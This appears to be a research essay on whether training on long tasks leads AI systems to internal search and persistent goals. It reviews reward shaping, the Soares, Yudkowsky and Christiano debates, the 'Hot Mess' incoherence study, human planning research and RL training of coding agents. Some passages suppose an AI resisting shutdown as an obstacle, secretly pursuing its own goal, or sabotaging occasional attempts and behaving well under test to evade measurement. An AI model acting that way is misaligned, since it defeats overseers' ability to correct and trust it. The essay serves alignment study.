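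The proof assumes that the skills for each length use separate parameters, apart from one shared set, and that the learner doesn't forget earlier stages. Neither is guaranteed in a real network. More importantly for the alignment argument, the prompt lists the problems in order, so the model has to carry out a long procedure but doesn't have to choose between plans.

The model improved somewhat on tasks without such a list. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after RL on single problems. But the model wrote out its reasoning, so the improvement needn't involve any search in its activations.

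### Grading every step

An *outcome reward* is based only on the final answer, while a *process reward* is based on a grade for each step. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems, and trained a second model to predict their judgments. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this method improved performance by about 8% compared with checking only the final answers.

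Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether step grades are necessary in principle. Their learner has n recorded attempts, each with only a total reward. It looks for a reward function whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals, then trains on those step rewards as if someone had provided them. For any policy π, the error in its predicted total reward is, up to a constant, at most

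$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

𝓡 is the set of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often π takes an action in some state and how often the recorded attempts do. If C and the other terms stay the same, a task twice as long needs eight times as many attempts, which is polynomial rather than exponential growth.

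When the safe pays at the end for every correct digit, including those after a mistake, C is 10 because each correct digit appears in a tenth of random attempts, even though only one attempt in a million contains the whole combination. If a learner credits one digit with too much and another with too little, the errors might cancel in attempts that contain both digits, but the totals would be wrong in attempts that contain only one of them.

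The result assumes that the true reward function is in 𝓡, that the state contains everything that affects what happens next, and that the recordings cover the actions good policies take. Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't explain how a learner finds its first success. The silent safe remains just as hard, because its step rewards are all zero until the last digit, so splitting up the total adds no information.

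Language models fit the theorem's assumptions poorly. If each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, the last state contains the entire attempt. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that good coverage then requires recordings of whole answers like the ones the new policy will write, and that C can grow exponentially with length. The theorem therefore doesn't show that step grades are unnecessary for language models.

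Jia and colleagues also study grades that come from trying out continuations. They prove that a learner can use the *advantage* of any policy μ as a process reward. This is how much better an action is than what μ would do on average, if μ takes over afterwards:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

Without discounting, this is the original reward plus potential-based shaping with μ's value function as the potential, so the best policy stays the same. Rewarding each step by Q^μ alone can produce a worse policy because, like the bicycle reward, it doesn't subtract the value of the state the agent leaves.

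### Easier to learn, or easier to do?

One interpretation is that these aids weaken the pressure to search by letting reactive habits succeed. With a good shaping potential, the agent only needs to look one step ahead, and a demonstration shows it the route. The designer, the demonstrator, or a grader that tried out continuations has already done whatever searching the task requires.

A shaped reward arrives only after the agent has acted, so the agent still has to work out which action will earn the highest one. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't make that policy easier to compute. In the doubling world of Dong and colleagues, perfect shaping would give accurate feedback on every action, but the best policy would still have 2^(L+1) pieces. If no reactive rule that fits in the network is good enough, search still has an advantage.

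On the second reading, shaping, curricula and demonstrations strengthen the pressure to search, because they make long tasks learnable at all. When partial success earns reward, a partial search procedure can raise the score, and gradient descent can gradually complete it. The aids also bring longer tasks within reach, as in *H1*, where training only on chains of five made the model worse at them.

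The Sokoban results support the second reading. If we ignore the discount factor, the rewards for moving boxes onto and off targets are potential-based shaping, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential. These rewards are also misleading, because pushing a box onto the nearest target can make the level unsolvable. The networks trained with them still learned to plan.

Shaping, curricula and demonstrations probably weaken the pressure to search mainly on tasks where a reactive policy would have been good enough anyway. Demonstrations may be an exception, because they can keep a network close to habits that work fairly well. Baker and colleagues used a penalty to do this deliberately. Such a penalty makes it harder for the network to replace its habits with search, even if search would eventually earn more reward.

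## Do distant outcomes require reasoning from consequences?

Shaping, curricula and demonstrations all depend on somebody who knows the route to the goal or can recognize progress towards it. But some alignment researchers think nobody can foresee what will go wrong in the most important long tasks. They argue that a system that succeeds anyway must in some sense be choosing its actions for their effects.

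Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, responded to people who noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything and asked when those who had expected "agents" would change their minds. He replied that the models of the time were also poor at long tasks, such as new large-scale engineering projects, and that the two facts are nearly the same fact. He argued that in a large and surprising world, a system can reach its original target only if it turns back towards that target after getting past each obstacle, instead of drifting to a new one.

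Soares says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might start to say that one did if it could get rid of oranges, fetch apples from the pantry and plug itself in, whatever mechanism produced this behavior.

He adds that the system's goals need not match what its trainers rewarded. Human desires once served reproduction well, but people then invented birth control. An AI might likewise pursue a mix of things that correlated with reward in training, and treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

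It is easy to slide between three claims here:

- The system behaves as though it had a goal, reaching the same outcome despite obstacles.
- The system searches internally before it acts.
- The system has goals that persist across tasks, so it pursues the same thing whatever anyone asks it to do.

Soares's definition concerns only behaviour. The prediction about how long tasks affect a network concerns internal search, and people who fear that an AI will resist shutdown usually assume that it has persistent goals as well as internal search.

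### Re-aiming without search

A thermostat set to 20°C switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. This brings the room to 20°C from any starting temperature, even if someone opens a window, without the thermostat predicting anything.

A heat-seeking missile does the same with a moving target. Under a common guidance rule called proportional navigation, its sideways acceleration is

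$$a = N\,V\,\dot\lambda$$

where V is the speed at which it closes on the target, λ̇ is how fast the direction to the target is rotating, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stays fixed while the distance shrinks, the missile is already on a collision course. If the pilot swerves, the direction rotates and the missile turns. It doesn't compare possible routes or guess the pilot's next move.

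This kind of correction becomes more valuable as tasks get longer. Suppose a vehicle drifts about a metre left or right at random on every step. If it follows a fixed plan, it will typically be about √T metres off course after T steps, which is 10 metres after 100 steps and 100 metres after 10,000. If it checks its position and steers back after each step, it will be about a metre off however long the journey is. So long tasks in an unpredictable world favour feedback, which doesn't require search.

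The thermostat and the missile handle only the disturbances their designers planned for, though. A thermostat can do nothing about a broken boiler. The blender in Soares's example is striking because it overcomes several different obstacles, including some that no blender designer would have anticipated, so the variety of obstacles matters more than the length of the task. A reader who partly accepted the argument called long tasks only a proxy for varied and complex obstacles. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, is long but contains no surprises.

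### Could a rulebook do it instead?

Yudkowsky had defended a stronger version of the argument in an online conversation with Ngo in September 2021. Ngo suggested that following rules might be as natural for a mind as pursuing goals. Yudkowsky replied by asking why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. Reaching even a simple goal can take complicated behaviour because the world is complicated, so a rulebook that worked would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that". A system that models the world can instead search for an action x for which score(result(x)) is high.

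Soares made a similar point about research in an earlier comment that readers later quoted under his post. If a project produces one result a week and each result has three possible outcomes, a complete six-month plan has 3²⁶, or about 2.5 trillion, branches. A researcher who plans as the work goes along has to think through only the 26 results that occur.

This is close to Ginsberg's objection to universal plans, and Chapman's reply, that a rule needs separate entries only for differences that matter, still applies. But research is a harder case than stacking blocks, because a surprising result may call for new concepts, and nobody can write rules using concepts they don't yet have. Yudkowsky also notes that designing an experiment means looking for a setup whose result would depend on which hypothesis is true. Doing that for a new question probably requires predicting results.

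So for some tasks the argument does imply search, but not necessarily inside a network's activations. Yudkowsky himself thought that a system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by memorizing many shallow patterns while an outer program like AlphaZero's directed the search. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a 2022 post by Raemon, reports a similar view, that the difficulty lies in the search for powerful plans and arises equally for an "oracle" that only prints plans for people to follow.

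Yudkowsky also inferred how a system works from the results it gets. A person placed in different environments finds food in each, so he concluded that something inside them must effectively be searching for movements that lead to food. But a thermostat also reaches the same outcome under different conditions, so consistent outcomes alone show only that behaviour looks goal-directed. In a later discussion of the conversation, Yudkowsky asked readers to think first about "outcome pumps", meaning anything that reliably produces an outcome, and only afterwards about how they work. Much of his case therefore concerns what powerful systems do and leaves open how a network would do it.

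Ngo thought that the ability to pursue goals comes in degrees and depends on training. He imagined an AI scientist trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might reason brilliantly over that span but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because training never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that models can unexpectedly exceed such limits. As he recalled, the language model Transformer-XL was trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. Ngo found a tenfold increase unsurprising but would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one. If Ngo is right, training on longer tasks would supply the missing skill.

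### Is a good planner a system with goals?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's post that a system can be good at planning for X without wanting X. Suppose a model is good at answering "Which action would most increase X?", and somebody carries out each answer and then asks again. Together they will get around obstacles to increasing X. If the next question is about Y, the model will help with Y just as readily. Christiano said that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants, and that here they can control it by changing the question.

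A second reader made a related point using chess. A chess program can beat its opponent whatever moves the opponent makes, but it does nothing to stop someone from flipping the board over.

Christiano expected more powerful systems to want things. He thought a system that earned high reward in many different contexts was especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably went along with it. But he linked this to general competence and saw no compelling argument that long tasks in particular bring it about. He also asked for an example of a task that an AI couldn't do until it had wants. Another reader repeated Soares's answer to a similar question, which was to train a model only on text from up to 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it comes up with the indirect proposals that researchers later invented. This task tests original thought and doesn't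 have to be long.

Daniel Kokotajlo defended Soares by treating wanting as a matter of degree. In his view, language models already want things to some extent when they have suitable prompts and a surrounding program that keeps them on task. He treats whether people can see and control those wants as a separate, later question. This makes Soares's claim easier to accept but weaker, because a want that changes with the prompt doesn't persist across tasks.

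Another participant described how a system could complete a six-month project without having its outcome as a goal. A person reviews each hour of the AI's work and rates how useful it looks for the project, giving about 1,000 ratings at 40 hours a week. The AI is more likely to learn to aim for the reviewer's approval than for the distant result, much as an employee might. The participant accepted that this approach might perform worse, and that the reassuring features of the language-model agents of 2023 could disappear if most of their ability came from RL.

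Another commenter tried to turn the dispute into a forecast. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from a bookstore. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, systems as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. A reader answered that almost the whole disagreement was about the meaning of "tool-like", which nobody knew how to measure, so good novels alone couldn't settle it.

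One participant in the discussion proposed calling a system a tool if it has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its instructions. He thought that most language models trained only to predict text meet this criterion, while agents trained with sparse or distant rewards don't. He offered no experiment to support this, but no one else in the discussion linked sparse rewards to persistent goals as directly.

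Even a persistent goal doesn't have to override everything else. A critical review of Soares's post points out that an AI could want both to achieve a distant outcome and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first when the two conflict.

### Does looking further ahead pay?

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept that someone might build an AI that plans over years, and ask how much of an advantage it would have. They also define goals by behaviour, saying that an agent has a goal if trying to achieve that goal is the simplest explanation of its past actions. They count winning a chess game as a short-term goal and increasing a company's value over a decade as a long-term one.

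They expect extra skill to help less at long horizons, because forecasting errors grow with distance until the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. Heavy computation, for example, improves weather forecasts up to days or weeks ahead. They therefore expect AI systems to be more useful as engineers than as chief executives, and doubt that an AI with long-term plans would have much advantage over people who use short-term AI systems.

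Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army test scores as evidence from people. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85. But company heads' scores rose with company size, from 0.4 at the smallest companies listed to 0.6 at medium-sized ones and 0.85 at the largest. Barak and Edelman count decisions that affect more people as longer-horizon ones, so this rise suggests that skill still matters as the horizon grows.

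Soares argues that because the world is unpredictable, a system must keep correcting its course. Barak and Edelman conclude from the same premise that elaborate plans with many branches lose their value. Both claims can be true, and together they suggest that very long tasks favour frequent correction and short lookahead over deep search, as is often the case for agents with imperfect world models.

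Barak and Edelman also argue that a system's goals are unlikely to extend much further than its training objective. A language model learns to predict one token at a time. If it cared about its total score over a long text, it could write "blah" over and over. The first few would be hard to predict, but after ten or so the next would be almost certain. They note that GPT-3 didn't do this, because training scored each token separately. The argument is much less reassuring for a model whose reward depends on the result of a whole project, since a goal spanning the project would fit the training objective.

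| Argument | Behaviour that looks goal-directed | Internal search | Goals that persist across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares: obstacles are unforeseeable | Supported, if obstacles vary | Supported only where simple corrections fail | Not shown |
| Yudkowsky: a rulebook would be too big | Supported | Supported for new problems, but the search may be outside the network | Not shown |
| Christiano: high reward in many contexts | Supported | Not shown | More likely, whatever the task length |
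| Barak and Edelman: forecasts fail at long range, and goals follow training | Left open | Less useful at long range | Unlikely if training tasks are short |

### Do longer tasks produce consistent mistakes?

A capable system with a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models do. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

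$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from that average. An incoherence of 0 means the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 means its errors cancel out on average.

In the squared-error version of the measure, a model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0. If it picks the right option half the time and that same wrong option the other half, it scores 0.5. If it is right 90% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 10%, it scores 0.9. The measure therefore depends on how consistent the attempts are with each other, so even identical mistakes can count as incoherent if they are rare.

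Hägele and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. For the repairs, they recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions.

Questions that take longer are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones but considerably less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect and slightly reduced incoherence in most of them.

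Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

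The researchers suggest that random errors build up over a long attempt unless something corrects them, as with the drifting vehicle. Averaging o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged, but an agent can't average over actions it can't undo. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the ratio is a poor measure of danger. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent by this measure, yet it would hardly ever fail. Getting better at a task can even raise incoherence. In the example with one recurring mistake, improving from 60% to 90% correct raises it from 0.6 to 0.9. Improved accuracy doesn't explain the results for longer reasoning, though, because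 accuracy there was lower or about the same.

One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The paper measured whether errors agree across attempts, not whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. On a long task, an agent that spent a whole day competently pursuing one wrong goal, then pursued a different one in its next attempt, would count as incoherent under this measure. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues use the narrower term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

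Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, defended the finding on task length as extremely robust. He also argued that an AI secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would keep causing the same unwanted outcome. That is true if it acts on the goal in most attempts. An AI that sabotaged one attempt in ten in the same way would score 0.9, and one that behaved well throughout the test would make no errors to measure. Another commenter pointed out that randomness can also be deliberate, since the best strategy in some games is to move unpredictably.

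*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a simpler explanation for the comparison within questions: a long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look justified than a short one. Wrong answers would then spread over more options and raise the incoherence, even if the model hadn't lost track of any goal.

The choice of tasks probably limits the study most. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted fairly well, and they expect bias to dominate where the two don't match. Each task also needs a known right answer, so the study can't measure hidden or open-ended goals. One reader still saw the results as weak evidence against the usual fear, arguing that if AI systems typically became competent before acquiring the right goals, their failures should be consistent.

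The results are mainly evidence about whether failures look goal-directed. A network that searches internally with slightly unreliable predictions could settle on a different plan each time, so the results don't count against internal search. They also can't show whether a model has persistent goals, because the researchers compared attempts at the same question. A better test would give one model many unrelated long tasks, some with flawed rewards, and check whether its failures on different tasks tend towards the same outcome.

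## How do people complete long projects without planning them in their heads?

People are the best-known agents that finish projects lasting years, and Yudkowsky uses them as his example when he compares a rulebook with a hunter-gatherer. But people look only a few moves ahead in the games where psychologists have measured their planning depth, which suggests that such projects don't require deep internal search.

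### How deep is human search?

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares until one of them has four in a row. The first five moves can go 45 million ways, so no player can check them all. To estimate how far people looked, the researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model chooses a move like this:

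1. It scores positions by counting certain patterns of pieces, some of which it overlooks at random.
2. It finds the line of play that currently looks best for both players, tries out the next moves at the end of that line, and drops the ones that score badly.
3. It repeats step 2 until it stops at a random point, then plays the move that looks best.

A person's planning depth is the length of the best line the model finds with settings fitted to that person's choices. It was usually four to six moves, counting both players' moves, so people planned only two or three moves of their own. In games between 40 volunteers, the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. In a separate experiment, the squares that ten people looked at resembled those in the model's search.

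Practice made people search slightly deeper. Thirty volunteers played computer opponents, and their planning depth rose by about one move over five sessions. Their ratings rose by 90 Elo points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Depth also rose by about one move among 1,000 users of a phone app over their first 100 games.

When another 30 volunteers had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, they planned about 0.6 moves further but played no better. They also overlooked more patterns, which may have cancelled out the benefit of planning further.

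The figure of four to six moves is probably too high. Players' own reports and earlier studies suggest lower numbers, and the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. A version of the model that stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change gives lower depths. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* concludes that people facing an unfamiliar game rely on quick, shallow simulation.

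People can plan further ahead if a problem requires it. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used puzzles that required between one and eight steps of planning. At every level, the smallest planning depth that could solve the puzzle best explained people's first attempts.

*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes a long dispute over whether experts succeed mainly by recognizing patterns or by looking ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues think the two work together. The experts they studied were better at reconstructing relevant patterns from memory, and quicker recognition would let a player evaluate more positions in the same time.

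Even in a small task with known rules, people don't consider every possible sequence of moves. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 46 volunteers used two buttons to move between six boxes. Each move won or lost a known amount, and the volunteers tried to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. Eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences. A model that evaluated every sequence to the end matched 77% of the volunteers' choices. The best model matched 91%. It could stop evaluating a sequence early, especially after a large loss, and it favored boxes that had paid well in the past.

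The large loss was 140 for one group of volunteers, 100 for another and 70 for the third. The first group lost no money by ignoring everything beyond a large loss, because an equally good route always avoided it. The other two groups did lose money this way, since a gain of 140 could follow the loss, but they cut their search short about as often as the first group. They sometimes accepted a large loss at the start of a short sequence, but tended to avoid the same loss later in a longer sequence.

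### Ten parts at a time

People who plan five steps ahead can finish a project with thousands of steps only if the work is arranged so that nobody has to look much further. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates why this arrangement matters with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls from customers. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so a phone call ruins only the unit in progress.

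Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus then gets through a whole watch without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 times in 100,000. Hora completes a ten-part unit with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90% of the time, and needs 111 such units. To complete an unbroken run of *n* parts, a watchmaker has to add this many parts on average, including the wasted ones:

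$$\frac{0.99^{-n}-1}{0.01}$$

| Parts in the watch | Parts Hora adds | Parts Tempus adds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 116 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 1,170 | 2.3 million |
| 10,000 | 11,700 | 4 × 10⁴⁵ |

Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora to make a 1,000-part watch. Simon's rougher calculation gives 4,000. For a 100-part watch, Tempus takes only about 50% longer, so stable stopping points matter far more in long tasks than in short ones.

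The finished units also save Hora from having to remember much. After a phone call, Hora can look at the bench, see which units are complete, and start the next one, as a reactive policy would.

### Routines and instruments

Businesses apply the same principle to people instead of watch parts. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, argue that a firm stores most of its working knowledge in routines and retains it by carrying them out. On an assembly line, the arrival of a half-built car makes the next operation possible and signals the worker to do it. The worker can do it by recognizing what the car needs, without knowing the plan for the whole car.

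Routines are the human counterpart of options in reinforcement learning. Nelson and Winter compare them to individual skills, in which people make many choices automatically and without noticing. People might still compare alternatives unconsciously, so a lack of awareness doesn't prove that there is no search. But a practised typist can type "through" without thinking and has to slow down for "hguorht", which has the same letters. This suggests that the typist is using a stored sequence for "through".

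Instruments and written records do part of the work too. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, studied how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out where it was. Bazerman (1996), in a *Review Symposium* on the book, describes the procedure the crew used near harbour, usually once every three minutes:

1. Two sailors on opposite sides of the ship measure the directions of three landmarks.
2. They report the numbers over an intercom to a third sailor, who writes them in a log and reads them aloud.
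3. A fourth sailor draws each direction as a line on a chart. The three lines form a small triangle, and the ship is inside it.

The sailor measuring a direction only has to find the landmark and read a scale. The chart, the log and the measuring tools replace much of the mental work that a lone navigator would otherwise have to do. Hutchins points out that such tools contain the results of calculations that other people made long before.

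The procedure also keeps small mistakes from adding up. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams on several ships and found that the teams made a surprising number of errors but caught nearly all of them. Two lines are enough to fix a ship's position, but they cross even if one is wrong. With a third line, a mistake makes the triangle formed by the three lines larger. Frequent, reliable fixes let the crew keep steering back towards its course, as the drifting vehicle does by checking its position after every step.

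A team can even find a new way of working without anyone planning it. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship that lost an important navigation instrument while entering a harbour. After a chaotic period of trying different arrangements, the team settled into a new, stable division of labour. Some of the changes came from deliberate thought, but others came from individuals adjusting to what their own part of the job seemed to require, and the team was using the solution before any member understood it. Much of the search took place in what the team did rather than in anyone's predictions.

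### Loose plans and small steps

People plan long projects, but they often leave out most of the details. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins with a contrast the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin drew between two kinds of navigator. The European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with a destination and responds to the wind, waves, stars and currents along the way. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe the course.

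Suchman argues that all action, even action that follows a plan, is more like the Trukese navigator's. She compares plans to maps. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it, and a plan can be vague because the person carrying it out can see the situation. Buteau, in *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, quotes her example of planning a route through rapids in a canoe. The canoeist still needs skill to get through the rapids, and the plan can help by putting them in a good position to use it.

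Improvisation is less spontaneous than the contrast between the navigators makes it look. According to Bazerman, Micronesian navigators picture islands beyond the horizon, and even imagine islands that don't exist, to keep track of where they are. This suggests that they have a detailed world model, even if they don't use it to compare complete routes.

Governments work on problems that last for decades, and here too comprehensive planning may be the exception. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) imagines an official deciding what to do about inflation. In principle, the official could rank everything society values, list every possible policy, from strict central control without prices or markets to a completely free market, and work out which achieves the most. Lindblom thinks this method can work only for very simple problems. The official might instead aim to keep prices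 level, consider a few other goals such as full employment, and compare a small number of policies.

As *Assessing incrementalism* explains, these policies usually differ only slightly from one another, and the government keeps revising whichever one it chooses. Lindblom expects that if officials overlook an important consequence, some group that cares about it will object. Officials can also use what they learned from past steps to choose the next one. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)* gives the example of city traffic, where an official who knows what the city has already tried will think about the problem differently from an outsider.

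Lindblom supports his case with argument and examples rather than measurements. Some changes can't be made in small steps. For example, if a country switches from driving on the left to driving on the right, all its drivers have to switch at once. Small steps work best when each one is tolerable by itself and the government can reverse it if it goes wrong.

### Who looks ahead instead?

One objection is that these arrangements only move the planning to other people and earlier times. Hora had to design a watch made of stable units. Engineers worked out the order of operations on the assembly line, and the Navy wrote the regulations that tell each sailor what to do. Even if a worker can follow a routine without searching, somebody may have searched extensively to create it.

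This is true of some routines, but not all. The tools and methods of navigation developed over many centuries, with each generation changing what it inherited, so no one had to foresee the whole system. Simon used the watchmakers mainly to explain how evolution could produce complex organisms without a designer. Combinations of parts that happen to be stable survive long enough to become parts of something larger. Trial and error can therefore replace foresight, but it may take a very long time and many failures.

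First-of-a-kind projects are harder to explain without planning. Nelson and Winter acknowledge that research laboratories and consulting firms don't fit neatly into their account of routines, because these organizations' main business is change. NASA had no routine for landing people on the Moon. Before choosing a method in 1962, its engineers compared landing a whole spacecraft directly, assembling one in Earth orbit, and sending a small lander down from a mother ship in lunar orbit. They chose the third based on predicted outcomes, which is search in the full sense. But no one person did this search in their head, since it took many people many months of calculations on paper and by computer.

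Small corrections also fail when a mistake becomes impossible to undo. Seifert and Hutchins describe a trainee whose ship was directly west of a harbour at noon and had to be back by four o'clock. Asked how much further west it could go, the trainee marked off four hours of travel from the harbour, forgetting that the ship also had to reach that point and return. If the harbour was one hour away, the ship had three spare hours and could go west for another hour and a half before turning back. Working this out takes only a little looking ahead, but a crew that kept going west until four o'clock would be hours late and could not make up the time.

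Third, people can reach distant goals by repeating short searches. Four-in-a-row players who look five moves ahead on every turn can guide a much longer game toward a win, as long as they can tell from the patterns on the board who is doing well. Hora's completed units and the ship's position on the chart likewise let people judge progress without thinking through to the end.

Human search may also reach further than the laboratory figures suggest, because a single step in a person's plan can be as large as "finish the degree" or "build the foundations". Five such steps could cover a decade. The laboratory tasks fix the size of a step in advance, such as one move in a board game, so they can't measure how far ahead people plan with larger steps. Ma, a researcher on the four-in-a-row study, told Medical Xpress (2023) that it was crucial to connect planning in the laboratory to planning in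 real life.

These examples are therefore strong evidence that people can complete long projects without any one person searching deeply through the individual steps. They are much weaker evidence that people can do so without any internal search, because everyone in them could look a few steps ahead when necessary. Most of them also had colleagues, tools and inherited procedures, so their success is less informative about how much planning a person would need to complete a long, unfamiliar project alone.

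## How are language models trained on long tasks?

A language model is first *pretrained* to predict the next token in a large amount of text. It can then write plausible code, but it has never had to get a program working. Laboratories turn the model into an agent by giving it tools and tasks and rewarding it based on the results.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Cursor trained a programming agent on long tasks. Cursor started from the model that Moonshot AI described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), continued its pretraining on text that was mostly code, and then trained it with RL. In each episode, the agent gets a codebase and a request. It can read and edit files, run commands and search the web, and it sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. The main reward comes at the end and depends on the finished code.

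### Eight attempts at one fix

Suppose the task is to repair a function that gives the wrong date in leap years, and a set of hidden tests decides whether the repair works. The agent makes eight separate attempts. Three pass and earn 1, and five fail and earn 0. GRPO, the RL method that Kobayashi and colleagues also tested, compares each attempt's reward R with the rest of the group:

$$A = \frac{R-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

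The mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success scores +1.29 and each failure −0.77. Training then raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in the successful attempts and lowers it for every token in the failed ones, in proportion to these scores.

In one of the successful attempts, the agent spends 20 steps editing the wrong file before it notices that the tests still fail, undoes its edits and finds the right file. Each of the 20 wasted steps scores +1.29. In one of the failed attempts, the agent finds the faulty line within three steps but then breaks another function, so finding the line scores −0.77. The method works only because, over many attempts, useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures.

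If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trains a robot planner on groups of six attempts and gets no training data from groups where all the rewards are equal. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups. Pretraining therefore has to make the agent good enough to succeed occasionally, as pretraining on video did in Minecraft.

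Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because when every attempt in a group is equally correct, dividing would magnify tiny differences in style. Without the division, the scores in the leap-year example would be +0.625 and −0.375.

### How long are the episodes?

The agent in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) averaged 23 reasoning steps per task. Several later training runs allow far more. *Li²SAO* (2026) gives a programming agent up to 300 turns and one hour per attempt, with a context window (the amount of text the model can see at once) of 128,000 tokens. *ToolAnchor* (2026) allows 100 turns and compares 16 attempts per task. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) sets no limit on turns but stops each attempt after 30 minutes and gives no reward if time runs out. Cursor describes long tasks that take hundreds of tool calls.

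Some newer models have much larger context windows. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) both describe windows of a million tokens. A summary by arxiviq, also titled *Kimi K3*, reports that Moonshot also used this length in RL. Moonshot had the finished model design a small chip in a single 48-hour run, but we can't tell from that how long its training episodes were.

### At most one bit

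A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per episode, however long the episode is. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 for p = 0.5, 0.95 for p = 3/8 and only 0.08 for p = 0.01. At a success rate of 3/8, eight attempts carry about 7.6 bits between them. If each attempt takes 50,000 tokens, the agent writes 400,000 tokens for those 7.6 bits.

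Ord compares this with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that a model late in pretraining still gets about 3 bits from each token it predicts, which would come to 1.2 million bits for the same amount of text. The major laboratories rarely publish their episode lengths, so he guesses them. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he assumes a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

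Ord points out that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it might learn much less in either kind of training. Rewarding partial success could raise the limit for RL. One bit about whether a repair worked may also be more useful than many bits about the exact wording of a forum comment. His best guess is that RL makes models very good at the kinds of task they practise but adds less breadth than pretraining did.

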